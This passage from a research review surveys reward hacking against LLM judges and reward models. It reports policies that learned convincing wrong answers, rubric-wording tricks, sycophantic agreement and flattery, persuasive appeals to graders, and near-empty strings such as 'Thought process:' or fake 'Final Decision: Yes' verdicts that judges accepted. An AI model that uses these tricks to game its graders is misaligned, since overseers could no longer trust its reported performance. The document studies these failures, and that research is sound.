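Some judges also see the working behind an answer, which should make errors easier to catch. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters by rewarding any answer the judge accepted. Each model acted as its own judge.

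In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics problems, each with a short reasoning trace and a final number. It judged these answers without a reference. DPO then trained the model on pairs of accepted and rejected answers to the same problem. After two rounds, a program compared the final numbers with the reference solutions, but its results were not used in training.

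Zhou turned off the models' extended reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left many wrong answers to study. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 72% of its answers on the full test set of 1,319 problems, and 21% were correct. After training, it accepted 94%, and 20% were correct.

Since the policy and the judge are the same model, training might have made the judge more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou had the original, untrained judge grade wrong answers from different stages of training. This check used 128 test problems.

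| Model | Wrong answers accepted, earlier | Wrong answers accepted, later |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44% | 93% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60% | 89% |

The number of wrong answers hardly changed, so the wrong answers had become harder for a fixed judge to reject. The 8-billion-parameter judge was the strictest at the start and the most easily fooled at the end.

A control run used the same data and algorithm but rewarded exact matches with the reference. It raised accuracy by three points and changed the gap between acceptance and accuracy by less than one. In the matching run with the judge's reward, acceptance rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. The flat accuracy is limited evidence against the judge's reward, because the control run's small gain suggests that two short rounds of this training could teach the model little arithmetic under any reward. The difference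 in acceptance between the runs is stronger evidence, and it suggests that the judge's reward caused the 14-point rise.

Zhou found that the wrong answers the judge accepted later were neatly structured, contained arithmetic errors, and were shorter on average than the earlier ones. This means the judge wasn't simply rewarding longer answers, but it is still unclear which feature it overrewarded.

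Other judges also respond to the feature, whatever it is. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers at the earlier stage and 57% at the later one. Gemma-3-12B accepted 76% and 92%, and Qwen3-14B accepted 57% and 77%. When Zhou required three judges from different model families to agree, all three still accepted 55% of the later wrong answers.

#### When the gap can be large

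A simple formula shows when such training is most misleading. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, FPR the judge's false-positive rate, and FNR the share of correct answers it rejects. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate $p$ and the true accuracy is

$$p - a = (1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,\text{FNR} \le 1 - a$$

The gap can't be larger than the share of answers that are wrong, because a judge can at most accept all of them. For the model that was right 21% of the time, the limit was 79 points, and the gap reached 73.5. When Zhou let a model of the same size reason at length, the model started at 84% accuracy on a related set of problems, and the gap after training was only 9 points.

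That gap was smaller because there were few wrong answers, though the judge still accepted 54% of them. The same judge could therefore look reliable on easy problems and badly distort training on problems that the policy usually gets wrong.

#### The judge could have solved the problems

The Qwen3-4B judge was capable of catching most of these errors. It solved 93% of the problems correctly without seeing the policy's answer. When it could see the answer and was told to recompute the result independently, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. It accepted 1.2% when Zhou required it to write down its own answer before comparing the two, with the policy's answer still visible.

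Here the judge could have done the calculation but relied on appearances, much as GPT-4 misgraded problems it could solve in the tests by Zheng and colleagues. The explanation therefore differs somewhat from the one for the reward-model tests, where a judge may have relied on confidence or authority because it had nothing better to go on.

#### Other models and computer programs

The result doesn't appear in every run. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three runs, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%, and in the other two it did not rise. Answers also became longer in the three affected runs, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. Length may therefore have contributed to the rise with Gemma, although it did not with Qwen.

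Selection alone can produce a similar gap. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and choose among them using its own judgments. With one program per problem, the share of programs the model accepted was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests. When it chose from 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed rose only from 27% to 29%.

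*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a similar weakness in a commercial system for assessing code quality. The judges gave too much credit for idiomatic names, clean structure and descriptive comments, and too little weight to defects that can be found only by reasoning through what the code will do. The evidence is limited because the comparison covers 54 code directories. Engineers scored 15 of them, and a model tuned to match those engineers scored the rest.

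### Rubric criteria met in wording only

Rubrics are meant to make vague judgments more precise. Instead of deciding whether a medical answer is good, the judge decides whether it mentions a particular symptom or recommends a particular test. Each criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and the judge sets $s_i$ to 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. When all the weights are positive, the usual reward is

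$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when points are added up, easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one. Suppose the correct diagnosis is worth 5 points, ten minor details are worth 1 point each, and the judge grades every criterion correctly. An answer with the correct diagnosis and three details scores 8/15, or 0.53. An answer with the wrong diagnosis and all ten details scores 10/15, or 0.67.

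But judges do make mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how training exploits those mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) to apply the rubrics. Their gold standard was a panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which applied the same rubrics but did not influence training.

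Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit. They counted a new credit as incorrect if all three panel members rejected it, and weighted each new credit by its value in the rubric. With the weak verifier, the incorrect share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend.

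The weak verifier's reward kept climbing after the panel's had leveled off, so new errors were still earning reward. The rising share of incorrect credits was therefore not simply a sign that the policy was running out of genuine improvements. Results on HealthBench, an outside medical test, are consistent with this. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end of training.

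#### How a verifier comes to credit a missing claim

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted all 53,447 incorrect credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the verifier gave credit when the answer met only some of them. If a criterion requires a drug and its dose, an answer might get credit for naming the drug. In 35%, the verifier treated something as stated when it wasn't in the answer. In the remaining 29%, it matched too loosely, often accepting an answer that was only on the right topic.

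In all these cases, the policy can earn credit by writing about a criterion's topic without meeting the criterion, even if it has no access to the rubric. Answers that touch on many relevant topics will earn more of this mistaken credit than narrow ones, and GRPO makes the broader answers more common.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both and changed little during training. The researchers see this as a sign that the failures are fundamental to checking rubrics. Another explanation is that both verifiers used the same rubrics. If many criteria have two parts, accepting half-met criteria will be a common error for any verifier. The classification also depended on GPT-5.4, a member of the panel.

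In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) take a more controlled approach by planting known biases in the judge.

#### When the criteria are met and the answer is worse

A more accurate verifier doesn't help with problems that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical policy trained with the strong verifier against the model it started from. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

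The judges also rated both models from 1 to 7 on several qualities, without using the rubric. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, and conciseness by 2.91. The answers had become longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight goes to things an answer should contain, and 9% to avoiding errors or other undesirable content. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of criteria for required content that the policy satisfied rose from 28% to 43%, while the share it satisfied for content to avoid fell from 52% to 50%.

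This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not train with a rebalanced rubric to see whether the decline went away. They also had only one training run per setting. The judges without a rubric are still language models, which might mark down long answers more than a patient or a doctor would. Such a preference is less likely to explain the fall in factual correctness.

#### Checking actions one by one

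A judge has a similar problem when deciding whether an agent, a model that acts through software tools, has completed a task. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 450 hand-labeled records of agents working in a simulated smartphone. When an LLM judge assessed the records on its own, only 53% of those it accepted were real successes.

The paper's own verifier leaves much less to the LLM. It compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message or adding a calendar entry, with the actions the task requires. A program checks exact details such as ID numbers, and an LLM judges only flexible content such as the text of a message, with extra checks against hacking. Of the records this verifier accepted, 99% were real successes. The comparison uses a fixed set of records, so it doesn't test how well either method would work against a policy trained to exploit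 it.

### Citing every possible reason

In most of these studies, the gold standard for reasoning or completeness is another language model. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, instead chose a task for which a program can compute the correct reasons exactly. The task is to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can find every minimal set of features sufficient to determine a decision.

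The true score depends on precision $P$, the share of the cited features that matter, and recall $R$, the share of the necessary features that the explanation cites. It combines them as

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and subtracts penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. Suppose three features settle a decision. An explanation that cites exactly those three has an $F_1$ of 1. One that cites eight features, including the three, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 3/8, so its $F_1$ is 0.55.

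The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with flawed versions of this score. One version checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to settle the decision. A sufficient set stays sufficient when irrelevant features are added, so this version can't detect padding. Another measured recall but not precision. All runs began from the same model, which had a true score of 0.731.

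| Reward used in training | True score afterwards | Features cited, start → end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score, run 1 | 0.838 | 5.3 → 3.9 |
| Exact score, run 2 | 0.905 | 4.0 → 3.8 |
| Sufficiency only, run 1 | 0.667 | 6.0 → 7.5 |
| Sufficiency only, run 2 | 0.639 | 5.1 → 8.6 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
| LLM judge | 0.865 | 5.3 → 4.2 |

In the first sufficiency run, the flawed verifier reported a final score of 0.940, while the true score had fallen to 0.667. In a typical late explanation, the model cited eight features when only three mattered. These explanations had become shorter, so a check for growing length would have missed the extra features.

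The LLM judge did no measurable harm, with a final score close to the 0.871 average of the two exact runs. However, Claude Haiku only had to identify which features an explanation cited, and the exact formula did the rest of the scoring. In a separate test, the judge preferred the worse of two explanations 9% of the time and tended to score slightly too low. Because the judge's task was narrow and there was only one run, the result is weak evidence that LLM judges are safe in general.

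Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency experiment in ten runs with different software, models and settings. In every run, the true score ended below that of the matching exact run, and in seven runs the gap was more than two standard errors. But the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference.

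They also tested the padding model on real access policies that it had not seen in training. It still cited nearly every feature, and its precision tied for the lowest of the versions they compared. $F_1$ had exposed the padding in another setting, but here the model had the highest $F_1$, at 0.779, because on these policies the formula gave higher scores to explanations that cited almost everything.

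## Flattery, agreement and persuasion

A policy can also raise its score by agreeing with a user who is wrong, praising the user, or telling the judge why the answer deserves a high grade. Researchers often call all three sycophancy, but the tactics exploit different weaknesses. Agreement raises the score when annotators preferred answers that matched the user's views, and praise raises it when raters enjoyed being praised. An appeal to the judge can work without any such labels, because an LLM judge receives the answer as part of its prompt and may respond to it as it would to a user's message.

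The research literature does not consistently separate these cases. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways of measuring sycophancy and points out that researchers do not test how people perceive the answers. The wording of an answer may not reveal which kind of sycophancy produced it. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text distinguished them with 57.8% accuracy, while the model's internal activations separated them perfectly from layer 14 onward.

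### Agreeing with the user

Annotators compare answers on the user's behalf. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that if annotators tend to choose the answer that shares the user's view, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the policy then agrees with users more often.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's published preference data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. The researchers used these features to predict which answer the annotator had chosen. They were right for 71.3% of new pairs, about the same accuracy as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

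Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The effect was small, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 56% chance of winning corresponds to a score lead of 0.24, about the same as the longer answer's lead in the first dataset that Singhal and colleagues studied. Truthful answers also had an advantage.

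Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its assistant Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model scored an answer that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the error, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer scored higher 45% of the time.

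The 95% figure probably overstates the preference for agreement. Each agreeable answer was the one that a related reward model scored highest out of 4,096, while the corrections were brief, written by people, and included no explanation. The answers therefore differed in polish and detail as well as agreement.

Human judges also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These crowd-workers did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up. Their errors suggest that annotators may choose an answer that agrees with a misconception because they find it convincing, rather than because they want to be agreed with. Collecting more labels from the same kind of annotator would not remove that problem.

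Selecting answers with the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers reduced two forms of sycophancy: adopting a user's wrong answer and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But repeating such mistakes became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was already present when that training began, so earlier training must have contributed.

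Sharma and colleagues also changed the reward model's prompt, adding an opening exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees to give them. The same reward model then selected less sycophantic answers, so part of its preference depends on what the user seems to want.

A harder test sampled 4,096 answers for each misconception from a policy instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model scored a sycophantic answer highest about 75% of the time. About 25% of the time, the sample contained no truthful answer, so even a perfect judge would have had to choose a sycophantic one. For roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model therefore preferred a sycophantic answer even though a truthful one was available.

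### Agreement in newer reward models

Fein and colleagues ran a simpler test on the five reward models whose length and confidence biases they had measured. They added "I think the answer is ..." to a question, completing the sentence with either a wrong or a correct option. They kept only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without the suggestion, to exclude cases where it could reasonably favor the user's suggestion.

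The table shows how often each reward model preferred the user's answer. Ideally, the rate would be 0% when that answer is wrong and 100% when it is correct.

| Reward model | Wrong suggestion, all datasets | Wrong suggestion, mathematics | Wrong suggestion, PlausibleQA | Correct suggestion, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 86.9% | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 59.6% | 33.6% | 84.0% |
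| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 25.2% | 19.5% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 75.6% | 26.5% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 51.0% | 11.7% | 89.3% |

A rate above 50% means a policy would win more often by repeating the user's wrong answer than by correcting it. Skywork-Llama-8B is just above 50% on mathematics, although it had picked the right answer to all of these questions before the user gave a wrong one.

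DeBERTa's results are harder to interpret. It followed correct and wrong suggestions at almost the same rate, and a correct suggestion often led it away from an answer it had previously chosen. Some of its earlier successes were probably due to chance. AllenAI-Llama-8B more clearly deferred to suggestions, accepting nearly every correct one and more than half of the wrong ones.

Deference can be useful when the user knows more than the judge. On questions that AllenAI-Llama-8B originally got wrong, a correct suggestion led it to the right answer between 70% and 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, which was the least misled by wrong suggestions, the range was 35% to 57%. Helpful and harmful agreement overlap, which may be why a simple correction to the reward models could not remove harmful agreement without weakening helpful agreement.

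### Praise and the GPT-4o update

Praise is most likely to earn a high score when the person receiving it also gives the rating. Sharma and colleagues measured a related behavior by asking five AI assistants for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions. The assistants were more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it. This bias increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, and *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) reports that best-of-n sampling also makes it worse. The measure mixes praise with agreement, though, because a user who says "I really like this poem" is stating an opinion that the assistant can agree with.

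The best-known case in a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that these changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

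A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose an agreeable answer scores 0.2 higher than a balanced one on user ratings and 0.1 lower on the primary signal. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the agreeable answer scores 0.04 lower overall. If the primary signal's weight drops to 60%, the agreeable answer scores 0.02 higher. Training then favors agreeable answers, even though their scores on each signal are the same as before.

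Users found that the model flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and it supplied them.

OpenAI's standard evaluations before release showed no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers reported that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and decided to trust the favorable results.

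On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model. OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing and let behavioral problems block a launch even when user tests look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

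The episode is strong evidence that momentary approval is a poor measure of a good answer, but weaker evidence of errors in a learned judge. Reinforcement learning scores new answers that no user has rated, so the added signal probably came from a model that predicts ratings, though OpenAI's posts do not describe one. That model may have predicted the ratings accurately, since users in the trial liked the update. OpenAI published no experiment that tested the changes one at a time, so it is uncertain how much the new signal contributed.

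*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a policy to raise the predicted chance that a user would react with "love". The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2% with moderate optimization and 2.8% with stronger optimization. In some conversations the policy said goodbye at every turn. Users may leave such reactions at the end of a satisfying conversation, in which case a goodbye would predict approval without causing it.

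### Persuading the judge

An answer can also address the judge directly. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested seven persuasion techniques on mathematical solutions, where rhetoric should not affect the grade. The researchers had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors for up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, and human reviewers checked that the reasoning was coherent. They then added persuasive sentences and asked 14 LLM judges to grade the solutions from 0 to 5.

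The table covers four of these judges: Qwen2.5 with 14 and 72 billion parameters, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Each case is one judge on one benchmark, which gives 24 cases per technique. Hwang and colleagues averaged the changes only over cases where the score rose. The last column shows the average over all 24 cases, calculated from their published results.

| Technique | Added appeal | Cases where the score rose | Average rise in those cases | Average change in all cases |
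|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The judge has approved similar reasoning before | 22 | 3.55% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | The effort deserves a fair return | 23 | 2.34% | +2.2% |
| Identity | A model that values logic will agree | 20 | 2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority | An expert has validated the solution | 18 | 2.49% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | The judge has the expertise to see the solution's merit | 16 | 1.21% | +0.4% |
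| Majority | Most people agree with the solution | 11 | 1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | The solution has limits but took effort in hard circumstances | 7 | 0.89% | −1.0% |

Most of these effects are small. The four judges gave the faulty solutions an average of 3.5 out of 5 without any persuasion. An appeal to consistency raised that average by about 0.11 points, and flattery raised it by about 0.01. Partial credit may be fair for a solution with one error, but the judges' initial leniency matters far more than the flattery. The largest increase was 8.0%, for GPT-3.5 with the consistency technique on a benchmark of only 40 questions.

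Hwang and colleagues conclude that all the judges are vulnerable, but persuasion usually lowered the scores GPT-4o gave. Scores rose in 14 of 42 cases and fell by 0.7% on average. Claims of majority support lowered them on all six benchmarks, by as much as 6.5%. But reciprocity raised them on five of the six, so a policy trained against GPT-4o could gain by using that technique and avoiding the others.

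Larger judges were not reliably more resistant to persuasion. It succeeded more often with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 than with the 8-billion version, and more often with GPT-4o than with GPT-4o mini. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge resisted the appeals to pity and majority opinion that raised the 14-billion Qwen judge's scores. But the consistency technique raised the larger Qwen judge's scores by 4.0% on average, compared with 2.4% for the smaller one.

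Combining techniques had a stronger effect. Consistency and identity together raised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge's scores by 5.8% to 10.6%, depending on the benchmark. The baseline in these comparisons is the original solution with no neutral sentence of similar length added, so some of the change could come from adding text of any kind.

Persuasion also affected pairwise judging, mostly by breaking ties. Without persuasion, the same judge preferred solution A in 36% of comparisons and solution B in 41%, and called the rest ties. After the researchers added an appeal to consistency to A, the judge preferred A in 42% and B in 40.5%.

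Hwang and colleagues suggest that judges trained on conversation carry over its social habits, such as rewarding effort or accepting praise. Findings about assistants make this plausible. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, studied 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, from five model lineages. The base models largely did not drop an answer when the user objected, but every checkpoint with further training did. LLM judges usually have such training too, but neither study tests whether the training makes them easier to persuade.

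Telling the judge to ignore persuasion helped only with some techniques. Asking it to explain its reasoning tended to increase the bias, because the persuasive language often became part of the explanation.

### Whether policies learn to flatter judges

These persuasion results all come from probes. Training can reinforce a compliment to the judge only if the policy first writes one, and a policy solving mathematics problems is unlikely to write one. The gain in reward would also be small. If scores within a GRPO group had a standard deviation of one point, the average gain from flattery would add about 0.01 to an answer's advantage, compared with 0.11 for consistency. With a judge that answers YES or NO, either technique would increase the reward only when it changed the verdict.

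Mahmoud and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues in which policies learned to write long evaluations of their own answers that fooled rubric verifiers. This is close to persuasion, since the policy tries to do part of the judge's work, but it does not flatter the judge. It also differs from simply claiming that an answer is correct, which can pass even when there is no solution to evaluate.

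In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), researchers trained a policy to continue conversations, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the judge. The policy drifted toward repeated affirmations, excessive politeness, long replies and unnecessary questions. The judge rewarded the politeness even though it was directed at the other speaker in the dialogue. The same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers had not used for training because of its cost and rate limits.

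## Near-empty answers and phrases that pass on almost any question

Some judges accept responses that contain no answer, even when the judges are given the correct answer to compare against. Two research groups discovered this when policies in training stopped solving problems.

### Two training runs that went wrong

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao and colleagues describe training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as its judge. Early in the run, the smaller model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and stayed that short.

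After training the policy, the researchers gave it 5,000 other questions. It answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct.

At that rate, training gave the policy little incentive to go back to solving problems. A real attempt earns the reward only if the judge accepts its final answer, so attempts would have to succeed more than 90% of the time to earn more reward than an opener. The run's small KL penalty did not prevent the collapse.

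Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran into the problem in *From Accuracy to Robustness* while trying to fix overly strict answer checkers. Programs that use fixed rules to compare mathematical answers with a reference rejected 14% of correct answers on average, for example by treating 45° and π/4 as different angles. They therefore passed every answer that the program rejected to an LLM judge. For one version, they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on about 20,000 examples and called it R1-Distill-Verifier. After fine-tuning, the judge recovered 62% of the wrongly rejected answers, up from 49%.

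This arrangement recovers correct answers that would otherwise be rejected, but it also gives every wrong answer a second chance to pass. The policy only has to fool the LLM to earn a reward.

GRPO training on mathematics problems looked normal for about 450 steps, and then the reward jumped. As a gold standard, the researchers had GPT-4o grade responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. Its grades did not rise with the reward, and they fell steeply toward the end. Most of the exploits were either a single symbol, such as "{", or a long string of random characters.

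The same verifier failed on two other datasets. The reward diverged from GPT-4o's grades at about step 400 on a second set of mathematics problems and at about step 200 on science questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test, the policy trained on the science questions scored 35.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 36.4%. A policy trained with the rule-based program alone scored 41.4%.

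Two published transcripts suggest how such responses pass. In the first, the problem was 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30 and the reference answer was 0.3. The policy had written only a symbol, but the judge described the response as a set containing the single number 0.3 and concluded that this was equivalent to 0.3. It seems to have taken the number from the reference answer. In the second, the judge copied out a string of random characters, stopped reasoning and declared the string equivalent to the reference.

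### Ten short strings on five benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues then tested how widely judges accept such responses. They used four strings without words (a space, a period, a comma and a colon) and six openers. The openers were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the Chinese, Japanese and Spanish words for "solution".

They submitted each string as the response to all 18,252 questions in five benchmarks. GSM8K has grade-school mathematics problems, MATH has high-school problems, and AIME has olympiad-level problems. Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning have more general questions. None of the strings answers any question, so every YES from a judge is a false positive. The standard prompt included an instruction to say NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

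| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate | String and benchmark with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | Blank space, AIME |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | Blank space, AIME |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:", GSM8K |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | "Thought process:", Multi-subject RLVR |
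| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", MATH |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | Blank space, MATH |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", AIME |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |

A low average acceptance rate can hide a serious weakness. On AIME problems, General-Verifier, a model trained specifically to check answers, accepted "Solution" as an answer 0.1% of the time and "Thought process:" 87% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet never accepted a blank space on Multi-subject RLVR but accepted one on 58% of MATH problems. Testing one string on one benchmark could easily make either judge look safe.

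GPT-4o's errors also matter because researchers often use it as a gold standard. In the run by Huang and colleagues, its grades exposed the policy's use of symbols and random characters. Those grades might have been less useful if the policy had settled on "Let's solve this problem step by step." instead.

Phrases similar to the English openers can also pass. Zhao and colleagues tested six of them on GPT-4o. On the grade-school problems, it accepted "Let's do this step by step." 50% of the time and "mental process" 16% of the time.

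Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this flaw. On 500 responses in which a model attempted the problems, Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But a test of real attempts contains few, if any, of the empty responses that this judge wrongly accepts.

### Missing content, claims of correctness and fake verdicts

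Huang and colleagues tested a wider range of responses, writing 13 kinds of strings. For each of 471 mathematics problems, they picked one string of each kind at random and measured how often 16 judges accepted the strings. The strings influence the judges in three broad ways.

Some responses, such as a stray symbol, 1,000 random characters, or the openers in the previous test, give the judge nothing to check. The judge can reject them just by noticing that they contain no answer.

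Other near-empty answers only claim to be correct. The response may be the single word "True", a statement that advanced algorithms have confirmed the answer, or an introduction to a proof from "the following theorems" with no theorems or answer after it. Such responses may succeed because they resemble the conclusion that the judge has to write.

The rest are fake system notices, instructions to return a positive result, or the verdict "Final Decision: Yes". The verdict is sometimes placed inside web-page or LaTeX code. Like the persuasive appeals that Hwang and colleagues tested, these strings are aimed at the judge, but they come without a solution.

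The table shows acceptance rates for eight of the judges, calculated by averaging the published rates for the kinds in each group.

| Judge | No content | Claim of correctness | Instruction or verdict | All 13 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25% | 25% | 22% | 24% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier (1.5B) | 20% | 17% | 20% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 22% | 14% | 8% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 12% | 9% | 15% | 12% |
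| General-Verifier (1.5B) | 12% | 12% | 3% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 2% | 5% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2% | 1% |
| xVerify (3B) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

No group works best against every judge. General-Verifier mostly rejected fake instructions and verdicts but was four times as likely to accept a bare claim. Acceptance rates also vary within a group. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted 78% of the responses that announced an explanation without giving one, but only 13% of single-word responses such as "True". Qwen2.5-72B was most vulnerable to fake system notices, accepting 10% of them.

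The Qwen models specialized in mathematics were much easier to fool than general Qwen models of the same size, so being better at mathematics evidently doesn't make a model better at noticing that a response contains no mathematics. At 7 billion parameters, for example, the mathematics model was fooled 23% of the time on average, and the general model 4%.

### Larger judges are not always safer

Zhao and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest model had the lowest false-positive rate on the ten strings, but its verdicts on real responses barely agreed with GPT-4o's, so it was useless as a judge. The false-positive rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

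The researchers offer a hypothesis for each stage. The smallest model may compare texts literally and reject anything that looks different. Models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters may detect a rough similarity but be unable to check the details, while those with 7 or 14 billion can compare the texts carefully. The researchers report that the largest models sometimes solve the problem themselves and compare their own solution with the reference. When the two match, the judge outputs YES without properly considering the response.

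The Llama 3 judges do not fit this account well, because the 8-billion-parameter model was fooled almost as often as the 70-billion one. In tests by Huang and colleagues, larger general Qwen2.5 models were mostly harder to fool, with average acceptance falling from 6% at 1.5 billion parameters to 1% at 72 billion.

Qwen2.5-72B is one of the worst judges in the study by Zhao and colleagues and one of the best in the study by Huang and colleagues. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Zhao and colleagues gave it the question and asked for an immediate verdict. The prompt that Huang and colleagues describe for judges without special training leaves out the question, lets the judge reason, and tells it to reject nonsense such as a random string.

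### Reasoning first and taking a vote

Zhao and colleagues also asked four judges to reason before giving a verdict, sampled five verdicts for each response, and took the majority. The table gives the average false-positive rate for the ten strings, first with an immediate verdict and then with reasoning and voting.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | All five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% → 87.6% | 22.1% → 51.6% | 3.9% → 4.2% | 12.6% → 40.4% |
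| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% → 95.5% | 78.7% → 81.0% | 54.0% → 38.1% | 66.8% → 50.9% |
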